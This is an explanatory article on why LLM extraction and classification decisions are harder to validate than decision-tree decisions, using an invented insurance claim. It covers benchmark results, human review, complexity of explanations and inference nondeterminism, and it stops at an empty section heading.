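# Why LLM decisions are harder to validate than decision trees, and what this means for human review

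## Extraction, classification and what it means to validate a decision

Much office work consists of reading a document and deciding what to do about it. An insurer reads a claim letter and pays or refuses. A hospital reads a discharge summary and enters the diagnoses in a register. Most of this work is extraction or classification. Extraction means copying or inferring a value, such as a date or a diagnosis, from a document into a named field. Classification means assigning a case one label from a fixed list. People and hand-written rules used to do both. Many organisations are now trying large language models (LLMs), neural networks that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The European Union's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, mostly still as proofs of concept. Typical uses included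 extracting data from invoices and medical reports. The insurers cited hallucination, meaning inaccurate output, more often than any other risk.

Extraction generally covers only a predefined set of facts (Grishman, 2025). In Grishman's example about the career of Fred Flintstone, the table has no place for Flintstone's marriage, so the marriage is left out. Extraction also has to handle differences in wording. "Was named" and "became" can both report the same kind of appointment, and a pronoun such as "he" must be replaced with a name before it is useful in a table. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) gives the standard picture of classification, in which a procedure assigns a case it has never seen to one of a specified number of classes that do not overlap. Its examples include diagnosing a condition from symptoms and judging whether a severe thunderstorm is unlikely, possible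 or probable.

### Rules, learned trees and language models

Written rules are the simplest of the three kinds of system that do this work. A specialist states a rule, such as "if the theft happened outside the policy period, reject the claim", and a programmer enters it. A decision tree arranges such tests as a fixed set of branching questions, where each answer determines the next question or the outcome. People can draw a tree by hand, or a program can learn one from past cases. Quinlan's program ID3 takes cases whose class is already known and looks for the question that best separates the classes. He illustrates this with 14 Saturday mornings, nine suitable for some activity and five not, each described by its outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. ID3 puts the outlook at the top of the tree because knowing it removes 0.246 bits of uncertainty about the class (one bit is the uncertainty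 of a fair coin toss), compared with 0.151 for humidity and less for the other two. It then repeats the search inside each branch.

An LLM works from a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary language, and the document itself, and it writes out an answer without anyone having written down its rules. According to *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025), expert systems and decision trees let a user trace each decision through explicit rules but need their input as a table of values, while LLMs can take raw text but reason in free-form prose that is hard to verify or audit.

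The expert systems of the 1970s ran on rules that engineers drew out of specialists in interviews. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built to identify the bacteria behind severe infections, had about 600. Quinlan estimated that such interviews produced a few rules a day, while a complex task might need hundreds or thousands, and this "bottleneck" was a main reason for learning trees from examples instead. Neither approach could read documents, so MYCIN got its facts from a physician who typed answers to its questions, and a learned tree got them from the columns of a table. Programs that read documents developed separately. *Hybrid OCR-LLM Framework for Enterprise-Scale Document Information Extraction Under Copy-heavy Task* (2025) traces them from rules and templates, through statistical models that still needed hand-crafted features, to pre-trained language models and finally LLMs that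 take the task as an instruction. Rules could not cope with varied wording. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) first tried rules alone to extract established facts from criminal-court opinions and found them insufficient, because one can hardly list every combination of words in which a court may state a fact.

Current systems often mix the approaches. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) turned 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables. They used rules for simple sections such as the patient's sex and LLMs for sections such as past medical history. For a third group, they applied rules first and used an LLM when the rules' output failed a check. The run cost 1,894.61 euros, less than a cent per summary. Earlier hand-annotated datasets covered a few hundred summaries each.

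### The stolen bag

An invented insurance claim involves both extraction and classification. A traveller writes to an insurer that a thief took a bag worth 640 euros on 3 March, and describes the theft as "reported to the hotel". The policy runs from 1 to 14 March. Under its rule, the insurer pays for a theft within the policy period if there is a police report and the value is at most 1,000 euros. It rejects the claim if the theft falls outside the period or there is no police report. It refers the claim to a person if the value is higher or any fact is unknown.

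An LLM reads the letter and fills in a form, entering 640 euros for the value, 3 March for the date and "yes" for the police report. Every field has an entry of the right type, so the form is valid. The entries meet all the rule's conditions, so the system pays the claim. But the letter mentions only the hotel. The hotel may have called the police, the traveller may have gone to the station later without mentioning it, or nobody may have contacted them. The LLM should have entered "unknown", so that the claim was referred.

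The rule worked correctly here. Anyone could trace the payment back through its conditions without finding the mistake, because the LLM made it before the rule was applied. A tree can use only a case's recorded attributes, and Quinlan calls those attributes inadequate when two cases have identical values but belong to different classes, since no tree built on them can tell the cases apart. The LLM's error creates this situation. Another traveller who lost a similar bag on the same day and holds a stamped police report would generate the same form, although the two claims deserve different outcomes.

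Nobody can say with confidence why a model would write "yes" in a single case, but *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes a plausible mechanism. A model that has to fill a fixed slot for every field is under what the paper calls "completion pressure", and it produces an answer whether or not the document clearly contains one. This field also makes the error more likely, because the letter contains no "yes" to copy. The model has to judge whether a report to a hotel counts as a report to the police, so what looks like extraction includes a small classification.

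A valid format is weak evidence that the contents are correct. In *ExtractBench* (2026), which tested six models on long documents, only 72.9% of fields were correct even in outputs with a valid format. *LLMStructBench* (2026) compared two ways of prompting five models of the DeepSeek-R1 family. The stricter one eliminated missing fields, but the number of faulty test cases fell only for the smallest model and rose for the other four. Practically every faulty case now contained a wrong value. For the bag claim, a wrong value would be worse than a missing one, because an empty police-report field would send the claim to a person and a filled one would not.

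The insurer uses an LLM to read letters because they are free text, which simple rules can misread. A program that searches this letter for the word "police" finds nothing and leaves the field unknown, which happens to be correct. The same program would fail on a letter that said "the police were no help", or on one that came with a *denuncia* from a Spanish police station. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) calls the insurer's arrangement "Model as Sensor". The model reads what rules cannot and proposes facts, and rules decide which proposals count. The paper identifies the pattern's weakness as the fact that "a fluent wrong reading looks like a right one".

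### Three questions inside one word

To validate a decision is to establish that it is right, and people use the word for at least three different inquiries:

1. How often is the system right?
2. Is this answer right?
3. Is it right for acceptable reasons?

Suppose the insurer tests its system on 1,000 old claims and finds the correct outcome in 970. That is a respectable error rate, but it doesn't show whether the system decided the stolen-bag claim correctly. Suppose another traveller then writes "reported to the police, copy attached". The LLM enters "yes", the rule pays, and the payment is correct. But if the model enters "yes" whenever it meets the word "reported", it was right by luck, and it will make a mistake when a traveller has reported a theft only to the hotel. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, use the field's usual name for models that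 rely on such accidental cues, "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner.

Acceptable reasons do not guarantee a right answer either. If a traveller writes that a police report exists when there is none, an LLM that enters "yes" has read the letter correctly, but the insurer still pays a claim it should not. Checking the extracted value against the document therefore does not validate the payout, which has to be checked against the policy and what actually happened.

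Even when the error rate is low, the reasons for a decision matter if the letters change, because a test on old claims can't show whether a cue will keep working. They also matter to a claimant who wants to dispute a refusal and needs to know what to dispute. Otherwise, for a steady stream of similar claims, they perhaps matter little.

*InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark from Fudan and Nanjing universities, provides the best measurement of how far the results of these inquiries differ. It tested six LLMs on 3,780 synthetic insurance claims. Each model had to judge every rule that applied to a claim, about 23 on average, and separately decide whether the insurer should pay. The table shows how the cases divide for the two models with the highest payout accuracy. The benchmark reports the middle two rows, and the others are calculated from its totals.

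| Share of cases | GPT-5.6-Sol | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule right, payout decision right | 31.85% | 12.70% |
| Every rule right, payout decision wrong | 5.05% | 1.98% |
| At least one rule wrong, payout decision right | 48.20% | 67.49% |
| At least one rule wrong, payout decision wrong | 14.90% | 17.83% |

Kimi-K2.6 made the right payout decision in 80.19% of cases, the highest share of any model, but judged every rule correctly in only 14.68%, the lowest share. Someone choosing a model by its payout decisions would therefore pick the one that most often gets at least one rule wrong. GPT-5.6-Sol judged 95.48% of individual rules correctly, but each case has 23 rules. If errors were independent, that rate would leave about 35% of cases without an error (0.9548 to the power of 23). The measured share was 36.90%. Four human claims experts, working on a sample of about a tenth of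 the case families, judged every rule correctly in 92.46% of cases.

The models judged the rules and the payout in separate requests, so a wrong rule judgment alongside a right payout does not prove that the payout rested on that judgment. Getting all 23 rules right is also a strict standard, since many of them may not affect the outcome of a particular claim. *BenGER* (2026), which graded LLMs on German legal problems, found that correct application of law to facts and correct outcomes were closely linked, and that right decisions based on flawed reasoning were rare but did occur. Both benchmarks show that reasoning can be right when the outcome is wrong, and vice versa, but how often this happens depends on the task and on how strictly the reasoning is graded.

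### The human in the loop

The usual remedy for doubts of this kind is a human in the loop, a person who checks a system's decisions and can change them, here called the reviewer. Under *Human Agency and Oversight*, the ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group on AI use the phrase more narrowly, for the capability to intervene in every decision cycle. They describe this as neither possible nor desirable in many cases, and call monitoring from outside "human-on-the-loop". In practice, organisations have a reviewer approve every case, have one look at selected cases, or audit a sample afterwards. This choice largely determines which of the three inquiries the reviewer can pursue.

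An audit estimates how often the system is right. Schwethelm and colleagues had three doctors compare samples of the LLM output with the original summaries, and accuracy ranged from 92.2% for test results and findings to 99.8% for allergies. The doctors did not correct the errors they found, and they did not review the great majority of the records. The team exempted the rule-based output from this check because of its "deterministic, auditable nature". The exemption was a reasonable way to save doctors' limited time, but a deterministic rule can make the same error every time, and a rule that can be audited has not necessarily been audited.

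Reviewing only selected cases works if the selection picks out the likely errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs* (2026), a study of heart-scan reports, sorted extracted values by a confidence score. In samples of 100 values each, 42% of those scoring below 0.7 were wrong, compared with 1% of those scoring above it. In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) suggest selecting by type of field instead. In their 49 ultrasound reports, the LLM excelled at dates and measurements, where human experts made protocol errors. The humans did better on negation and clinical terms, so the researchers would send people the fields that need interpretation. By that rule, a reviewer would check "police report" but not "date of theft".

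The insurer's own rule also selects cases for human review, by referring anything unknown, but the stolen bag claim isn't referred because the LLM never wrote "unknown". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that automated systems will hand unusual cases over to people. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built a way to pass the case to a person.

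If a person must approve every case, someone will review the claim for the bag, but the value of that review depends largely on what the person can see and do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes people who can only let a process run or halt it, people who make the final choice, and people who contribute at several points. At the insurer, these would be a clerk who can only block the payment, one who chooses between paying, rejecting and referring, and one who can change any field during processing and rerun the rule. All three need the letter, because a clerk who receives only the completed form sees a theft inside the policy period, a modest value and a police report, and has no reason to refuse.

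## How a decision tree's answer can be traced and proved

The insurer paid for the stolen bag because the form met the rule's conditions, and anyone can work out in advance the rule's result for every other form. Nobody can do that for the LLM that filled in the form, which is the main argument for decision trees in work of this kind. The argument is sound, but a traceable tree can still be wrong, and its paths often contain facts that made no difference to the outcome.

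### Learning a tree from old claims

Suppose the insurer has no written rule, only a table of ten old theft claims, of which it paid six and rejected four. To choose the first question, a learning program measures how mixed the outcomes in a group of claims are. Quinlan's ID3 uses information gain, the number of bits of uncertainty that a question removes. CART, another classic program, uses Gini impurity, the chance that two claims drawn at random from a group had different outcomes, if the first is put back before the second is drawn. If the insurer paid a share p of the group, the impurity is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². For the ten claims it is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48, and for a group with only one outcome it is 0.

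Seven of the ten claimants had a police report. The insurer paid six of them and rejected one. It rejected all three claimants without a report. The impurity is 0.245 in the first group and 0 in the second, and weighting the groups by size gives 0.7 × 0.245 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.171. The policy period separates the claims less well. The insurer paid six of the eight claims for thefts inside the period and rejected both claims for thefts outside it, so the weighted impurity is 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.30.

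So the program puts the police report at the top. (Information gain leads to the same choice, with 0.557 bits against 0.322.) It then repeats the search among the seven claims with a report. Only one of these was rejected, for a theft outside the policy period, so asking whether the theft fell within that period separates the seven perfectly, and the program stops. The finished tree rejects a new claim without a police report at the first question and sends a claim with one on to the second.

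The finished tree has two questions and three paths, so it is easy to follow, but it would approve a claim for a 20,000-euro watch. None of the ten old claims was for more than 1,000 euros, so the program did not add a question about value.

Most learning programs choose the best next question at each step and never revise an earlier choice. This is a quick substitute for finding the smallest possible tree. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) notes that finding that tree is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method is fast on every dataset.

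### The seven paths of the stolen-bag rule

An insurer that has a written rule can draw the tree by hand instead of learning it from data. Each question can be answered yes, no or unknown.

```
Was the theft within the policy period?
├─ no ........ reject                            (path 1)
├─ unknown ... refer to a person                 (path 2)
└─ yes: Is there a police report?
   ├─ no ........ reject                         (path 3)
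   ├─ unknown ... refer to a person              (path 4)
   └─ yes: Is the value at most 1,000 euros?
      ├─ no ........ refer to a person           (path 5)
      ├─ unknown ... refer to a person           (path 6)
      └─ yes ....... pay                         (path 7)
```

Each of the 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations of answers follows exactly one of the seven paths. One combination leads to payment, 12 lead to rejection and 14 go to a person.

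Drawing the tree exposes a flaw in the rule. Written as a sentence, the rule rejects any theft outside the policy period and refers any claim with an unknown fact, so a theft outside the period with an unknown police report gets both outcomes. The same kind of conflict affects 12 of the 27 combinations. A tree must give each combination a single outcome. With the policy period as the first question, nine of the 12 become rejections and three become referrals, but a different order of questions would change some of these outcomes. Somebody at the insurer should decide which order is right.

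Only path 7 ends in payment, and it requires a police report, so the insurer never pays on a form that lacks one. This proof covers all 27 combinations and needs no sample of old claims. A tester can also run all 27. A sensible addition would be a few forms at the boundaries, such as a value of exactly 1,000 euros or a theft on 14 March, to check that the program turns amounts and dates into the right answers.

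However, the proof starts from the form, so it does not cover the LLM's misreading of the letter, which sent the bag down path 7 instead of path 4.

The proof also needs a well-formed tree. Izza and colleagues require that every possible case fit exactly one path, and that every path fit at least one possible case. They cite published trees that break these requirements. Two recent learning programs produced trees with paths whose conditions contradict each other, and one well-known example has cases that fit no path, a gap that a default branch would close.

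### Four questions about a single decision

A path shows how a claim reached its outcome, but someone who disputes the outcome may have other questions, such as what would have had to be different. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) defined four such questions exactly and worked out how hard each one is to answer. The models they studied take a list of yes/no facts and return one of two outcomes. The insurer's rule fits this description if it returns "pay" when three facts hold (theft within the period, police report, value at most 1,000 euros) and "don't pay" otherwise. A second traveller, for example, might have lost a cheap bag outside the policy period and have no police report.

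1. What is the smallest change that flips the outcome? The second traveller would need two different facts, the date and the report. Formally, the question is whether some case y differs from the actual case x in at most k facts and has a different outcome.
2. What is the smallest sufficient reason? A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that fixes the outcome whatever the other facts are. For the second traveller, the missing report is enough by itself, and so is the date. For the stolen bag, the smallest sufficient reason contains all three facts.
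3. Is a proposed sufficient reason really sufficient? "Within the period, with a police report" is not a sufficient reason for paying, because the value could still be too high.
4. How many inputs lead to an outcome when some facts stay fixed? With a police report fixed, the other two facts allow four combinations, and one of them leads to payment.

The rule is small enough that a reader can answer all four questions by eye. Barceló and colleagues asked how the work of answering them grows as models get larger, and compared decision trees with ReLU networks, which are simple feed-forward neural networks. Each unit in a ReLU network adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

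| Question | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the outcome | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting the inputs that lead to an outcome | Polynomial | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which usually makes a problem manageable. For problems with the other labels, nobody knows a method that is always fast. If a problem is in NP, a "yes" is easy to confirm with the right evidence. For example, one run of the model can confirm that a changed case flips the outcome, but finding that case may require searching an enormous number of candidates. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for one would yield a fast method for every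 problem in NP. If a problem is in coNP, a "no" is easy to confirm with the right evidence. For example, a single counterexample refutes a proposed sufficient reason, but confirming the reason requires ruling out every possible counterexample.

The class Σ₂ᵖ (pronounced "sigma-two-p") combines the two difficulties. Finding a small sufficient reason in a network requires searching through sets of facts, and confirming that even one set is sufficient is a coNP problem. #P covers counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists, and researchers widely believe it is harder still.

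Trees are easy to analyse because a program can work upwards from the outcomes. To find the smallest change that would get the second traveller paid, it starts at the bottom question, where the value is already low enough and no change is needed. One level up, the police report would have to change, bringing the total to one. At the top, the date would also have to change, bringing it to two. The program visits each question once. Counting works in much the same way. Every case lies on exactly one path, so the program can add the totals from separate branches without counting any case twice.

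Networks lack this structure. Barceló and colleagues show that ReLU units can imitate the gates of a logical circuit. For inputs of 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) returns "not x", and one that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) returns "x₁ and x₂". A network can therefore encode any logical formula, so questions about networks are at least as hard as the same questions about formulas. Trying every input soon becomes impractical, because thirty yes/no facts allow more than a billion combinations and a hundred allow about 10³⁰.

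As the table shows, finding the smallest sufficient reason for an answer is NP-complete even for a decision tree. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) distinguishes the smallest reason from a reason with no unnecessary facts, which would stop being sufficient if any fact were removed. For a tree, a program can find one of the second kind in polynomial time. An example from *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) shows the difference. A small tree separates Cattleya orchids from other orchids by four features. For a plant that has all four, "fragrant flowers and sympodial growth" is a sufficient reason, and so is "one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth". Neither contains an unnecessary fact, but only the first is the smallest.

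Surprisingly, finding a reason with no unnecessary facts gets harder when the reason only has to make the outcome probable, say 95% likely, rather than certain. Bassan and colleagues explain that adding a fact to such a reason can lower the probability, so dropping facts one at a time no longer shows that no more could be removed. Finding a probable reason with no unnecessary facts is NP-hard even for decision trees.

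The theorems behind this comparison do not directly prove anything about LLMs. The models in the table take yes/no inputs. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) state in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that similar results extend to numbers and to more than two classes, but the inputs are still a fixed list of features. A claim letter has no such list, so someone would first have to decide what counts as changing one fact in it. The results also describe worst cases, so a particular network may be easy to analyse. They concern feed-forward networks, which are far simpler than an LLM that reads free text, but LLMs contain layers of a related kind, so there is little reason to expect the questions to get easier. Barceló and colleagues also do not present computational difficulty as the definitive meaning of "interpretable".

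Another limit affects trees themselves, because a sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the remaining facts, including combinations that never occur. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a tree that sorts small images into zeros and ones. A set of pixels may fail as a sufficient reason only because some arrangement of the other pixels that resembles no digit would change the answer. The usual remedy is to add a second model that recognises unrealistic inputs and excludes them. If this model is a neural network, finding a sufficient reason for the tree becomes NP-hard, even though the tree itself is unchanged.

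### Needless conditions on a path

The path through a decision tree can include facts that aren't needed to justify the answer, so it can mislead people, who usually treat it as the explanation. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) showed this using a tree for "A or B". The tree first tests whether A is true. If it is, the answer is "yes", and if it isn't, the answer depends on B. When A is false and B is true, the path includes both facts, although B alone guarantees a "yes". The falsity of A explains only why the program went on to test B.

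The two-outcome version of the insurance rule has the same defect. It refuses a claim for a theft by the path "within the period, no police report". If the insurer copied that path into a letter, it would give the traveller two reasons, although the theft being within the policy period had nothing to do with the refusal. In the seven-path tree, that condition is needed because a claim with an unknown date would have gone to a person instead.

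A better learning program cannot always avoid paths with unnecessary conditions. Izza and colleagues (2022) consider the rule "at least one of m facts is true". They prove that any tree that gets every case right, regardless of the order of its questions, contains a path with m conditions leading to an outcome that a single fact guarantees.

The problem is also common in practice. The 2020 study trained trees on 80 public datasets with two programs. One of them, Interpretable AI, is marketed for producing trees that people can understand. With its trees limited to six levels of questions, an average of 32.1% of paths contained at least one needless condition. For the other program, ITI, the average was 46.9%, and in some trees from both programs the figure was above 85%. All 24 example trees that the 2022 paper took from textbooks and research articles had at least one such path, as did the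 trees from programs that search for an optimal small tree. One of these, for tic-tac-toe, has a path with five conditions, although two squares settle the outcome.

A program can remove the needless conditions quickly. It takes the conditions on the path one at a time and lets the fact each one tests have any value. It drops the condition if no path to a different outcome becomes reachable, and otherwise keeps it. In the tree for "A or B", the only path to "no" requires both facts to be false. Letting A vary does not open that path, because B is still true, but letting B vary as well does, so the program drops A and keeps B. The running time is polynomial in the size of the tree. On the 2020 datasets, it averaged 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for ITI.

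Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not be called interpretable if the word means that their explanations are succinct. That seems a little harsh, because the unnecessary conditions are still true of the case, the full path guarantees the outcome, and a fast program can shorten it. An auditor checking that the computer followed the rule needs the full path. The shortened path is more useful to a claimant deciding what to dispute or a physician who should focus on the symptoms that matter.

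The shortened reason may not be the only one. The orchid example had two sufficient reasons, and Audemard and colleagues found an image of a handwritten digit for which a tree's answer had 482,185,073,664, some very different from one another. Presenting one of these as "the reason" would be misleading. Audemard and colleagues suggest looking for the facts that appear in every sufficient reason, such as sympodial growth in the orchid example, which a program can find in polynomial time. Changes that would flip the outcome are easier to handle, because a program can list all the minimal ones in polynomial time.

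### Large trees and many trees

Decision trees are often harder to review than seven-path examples suggest. In the 2020 study, the ITI tree for a letter-recognition dataset had 4,857 nodes (questions and outcomes together) and 2,429 paths. A computer can trace every answer this tree gives, right or wrong, and send a test case down each path, but no person is going to read all 2,429 paths to judge whether they make sense. The tree was right on only 68% of its test cases.

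Single paths also become unwieldy. The 2022 paper examines three paths, of 29, 42 and 48 conditions, in a tree of 9,969 nodes. Removing the unnecessary conditions left between 9 and 14, which is still a lot to keep in mind. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites a suggested limit of five to nine items for human understanding. It compared CART trees of at most four levels with trees of up to 20. The deeper trees gave explanations well over the limit and were less accurate overall, so a shallow tree need not be less accurate.

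Other researchers have changed the form of the tree or replaced it. The method in *Succinct Explanations With Cascading Decision Trees* (2020) shortened explanations of positive classifications by more than 40.8% compared with ordinary trees. A survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), describes a user study that presented the same kind of rules to people as tables, trees or written propositions. Tables performed best on accuracy, response time, confidence and ease of use. An insurer could easily try a table, since the seven paths of the stolen-bag rule would fit into seven rows.

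Random forests and boosted trees combine the votes of many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the data and takes a majority vote. Boosting adds trees one after another, each meant to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and weights their votes. According to *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026), such models tend to work well in practice and sometimes outperform neural networks. A claim follows one path in every tree, so no single path determines the outcome. One could print all the paths, but a hundred partial explanations, some of them for the losing outcome, would not together explain the result.

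Bassan and colleagues found in a 2025 paper that, for forests and boosted trees, all four of Barceló's questions become exactly as hard as they are for ReLU networks. Computing Shapley values, which score the importance of each fact, also goes from easy to hard. In general, the questions stay hard even if every tree has a small fixed size, but a program can answer several of them in polynomial time if there are only a few trees. For example, three trees with seven paths each allow at most 7³ = 343 combinations of paths, which a computer can check one by one. A hundred such trees allow up to 7¹⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 85 digits.

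The leading methods for explaining forests translate the trees into a logical formula and run a SAT solver on it, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The 2026 paper on circuits instead compiles the forest into a form that makes questions about its decisions easier to answer, and reports doing so much more efficiently than earlier compilation methods. Either approach may well succeed for the forest an insurer actually uses, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. But the insurer can't count on an answer in reasonable time for every claim, as it could with a single tree.

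Questions about a model's general behaviour can be easier to answer than questions about one decision. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that, for a fixed dataset, a program can find a set of facts that is sufficient on average and contains no unnecessary facts in polynomial time, even for neural networks. The corresponding problem for a single decision, which is the one a claimant with a refusal letter needs solved, remains NP-hard.

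## How an LLM reaches a label, and why the same input can give another one

The police-report field on the insurer's form could hold "yes", "no" or "unknown". The LLM reached "yes" for the stolen bag through arithmetic on the letter. An engineer running the model could log every step, but the log would contain billions of multiplications and no condition that a claimant could dispute. A second run on the same letter might also produce a different answer.

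### From letter to label

The model receives the insurer's instructions followed by the traveller's letter as one text. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each number into a vector, a list of often thousands of values, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the values by weights, which are numbers set during training, and mixes in values from other positions in the text. This mixing makes the vector for "reported" depend on "hotel" as well.

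Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, compare the last step to logistic regression, a standard statistical model that weights a few factors and converts the total into a probability. The layers end in a vector h. Every token i in the vocabulary has its own weights wᵢ, and multiplying these by h, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the token's score zᵢ. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

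pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the scores are 2.0 for "yes", 1.5 for "unknown" and −1.0 for "no", and every other token scores too low to matter. The exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 12.24, gives probabilities of about 60%, 37% and 3%.

A program then chooses a token, usually by a weighted random draw controlled by a setting called temperature, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. The program divides all scores by the temperature before applying softmax. At temperature 1, the insurer would get "yes" in about 60% of runs and "unknown" in nearly 40%. At 0.5, the share of "yes" rises to 73%. At zero, the program takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing at random.

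For a longer answer, the program adds each chosen token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next one. If the instructions ask for a few sentences of reasoning before the label, one different word early in the reasoning can change everything after it, including the label.

Fang and colleagues warn that the result is the most likely continuation of the text, which may not be the correct label. The 60% in the example is how often a draw would produce "yes", which may differ from how often such an answer is right.

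### A complete record without a path

Anyone who has the weights can repeat the calculation and inspect every activation, meaning every value a layer produces for this letter. A path through the insurer's tree is easier to follow, because it consists of questions a person can understand and leaves out the branches the claim never reached. An LLM has no such branches, since it applies the same operations to every letter and only the values differ. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, but they select that part with the same kind of arithmetic.

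In the last step, the score for "yes" is a sum, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ and so on, with one term for each entry of h, but these terms don't give a readable list of reasons. An analyst can interpret such a sum in an ordinary logistic regression because each term belongs to a named factor, such as the value of the bag. The entries of h have no names, and each depends on all the layers before it, so replacing h₁ with its own formula gives a much longer formula that still contains no condition like "there is a police report". Fang and colleagues make the same contrast between regression coefficients, which have a meaning, and the weights of an LLM, which nobody can interpret directly. Researchers have built tools to look for meaning in the activations, but the model does not come with a list of conditions to print out.

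The insurer can still experiment by deleting "reported" from the letter and running the model again to see whether the label stays "yes". This tests only one altered letter. To show that a phrase is a sufficient reason for "yes", the insurer would have to establish that the model outputs "yes" for every letter containing that phrase.

### Rounding and shared servers

Even with the temperature at zero, an LLM on a provider's server often gives different answers to the same letter. The best explanation, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, starts with rounding. Computers store the model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when it is added to the huge number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The lab added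 the same eight numbers in many random orders and got 102 different totals.

To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order when the batch has a different size. The insurer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws, makes the draws repeatable but doesn't affect the batch in which a request lands. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most LLMs, has parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. This is mostly not why answers vary, though people often blame it. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

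In the lab's test, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs. After the lab replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

Rounding differences are tiny, so at temperature zero they can change a token only when the two highest scores are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured this with a model of half a billion parameters. They processed each text alone and then in a batch of 32, and compared 32,640 token choices between the two runs. The top token changed in 62 cases (0.19%), and in all 62 the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3% of all the choices were that close. Nothing changed when they reran the texts alone. In a separate comparison of number formats, 320 choices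 changed in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps few digits, and none changed in a 32-bit format.

Batching is therefore a minor problem for a one-word label. In the invented scores for the bag, "yes" leads "unknown" by 0.5, and all 62 changes occurred at gaps below about a tenth of that. Long answers are more likely to change because they contain many choices. If each token had an independent 1% chance of changing, 63% of 100-token answers would contain at least one change. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of a small model's answers to a set of school mathematics problems differed somewhere when the model ran in a batch instead of alone. Training the model to keep its top two scores further apart reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

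The probabilities can change even when the chosen token stays the same. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters 50 times per setting, on four kinds of processor, with randomly chosen quiz questions filling the rest of each batch. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied. The scores before softmax varied by similar amounts whether the probabilities were extreme or not, so the difference comes from softmax. With two candidate tokens, a small shift d in the gap between their scores changes a probability p by roughly p(1 − p)d. A shift of 0.1 moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.525, but one of 0.990 only to 0.991.

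Middling probabilities therefore mean that a rerun may give a different answer, though at temperature zero the answer changes only if the top two tokens swap places. Above zero, any shift in the scores also changes each token's chance of being drawn. Fu and colleagues saw more variation in larger batches, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw almost no such increase in the model they examined. They also found that a model can pass a repeatability test by accident. Their model gave the same scores at every batch size they tried when the texts were 512 tokens long, but with 384-token texts, batches of 8 or 16 changed more than half of the score gaps.

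An organisation that runs its own model can remove this source of variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a free program for serving LLMs. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty say such fixes can reduce speed by up to half.

Customers of a hosted model have less control, and often can't set the temperature to zero. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that includes a temperature can return an error. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting. A contributor to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, reports that the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings.

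### Reworded instructions and renamed labels

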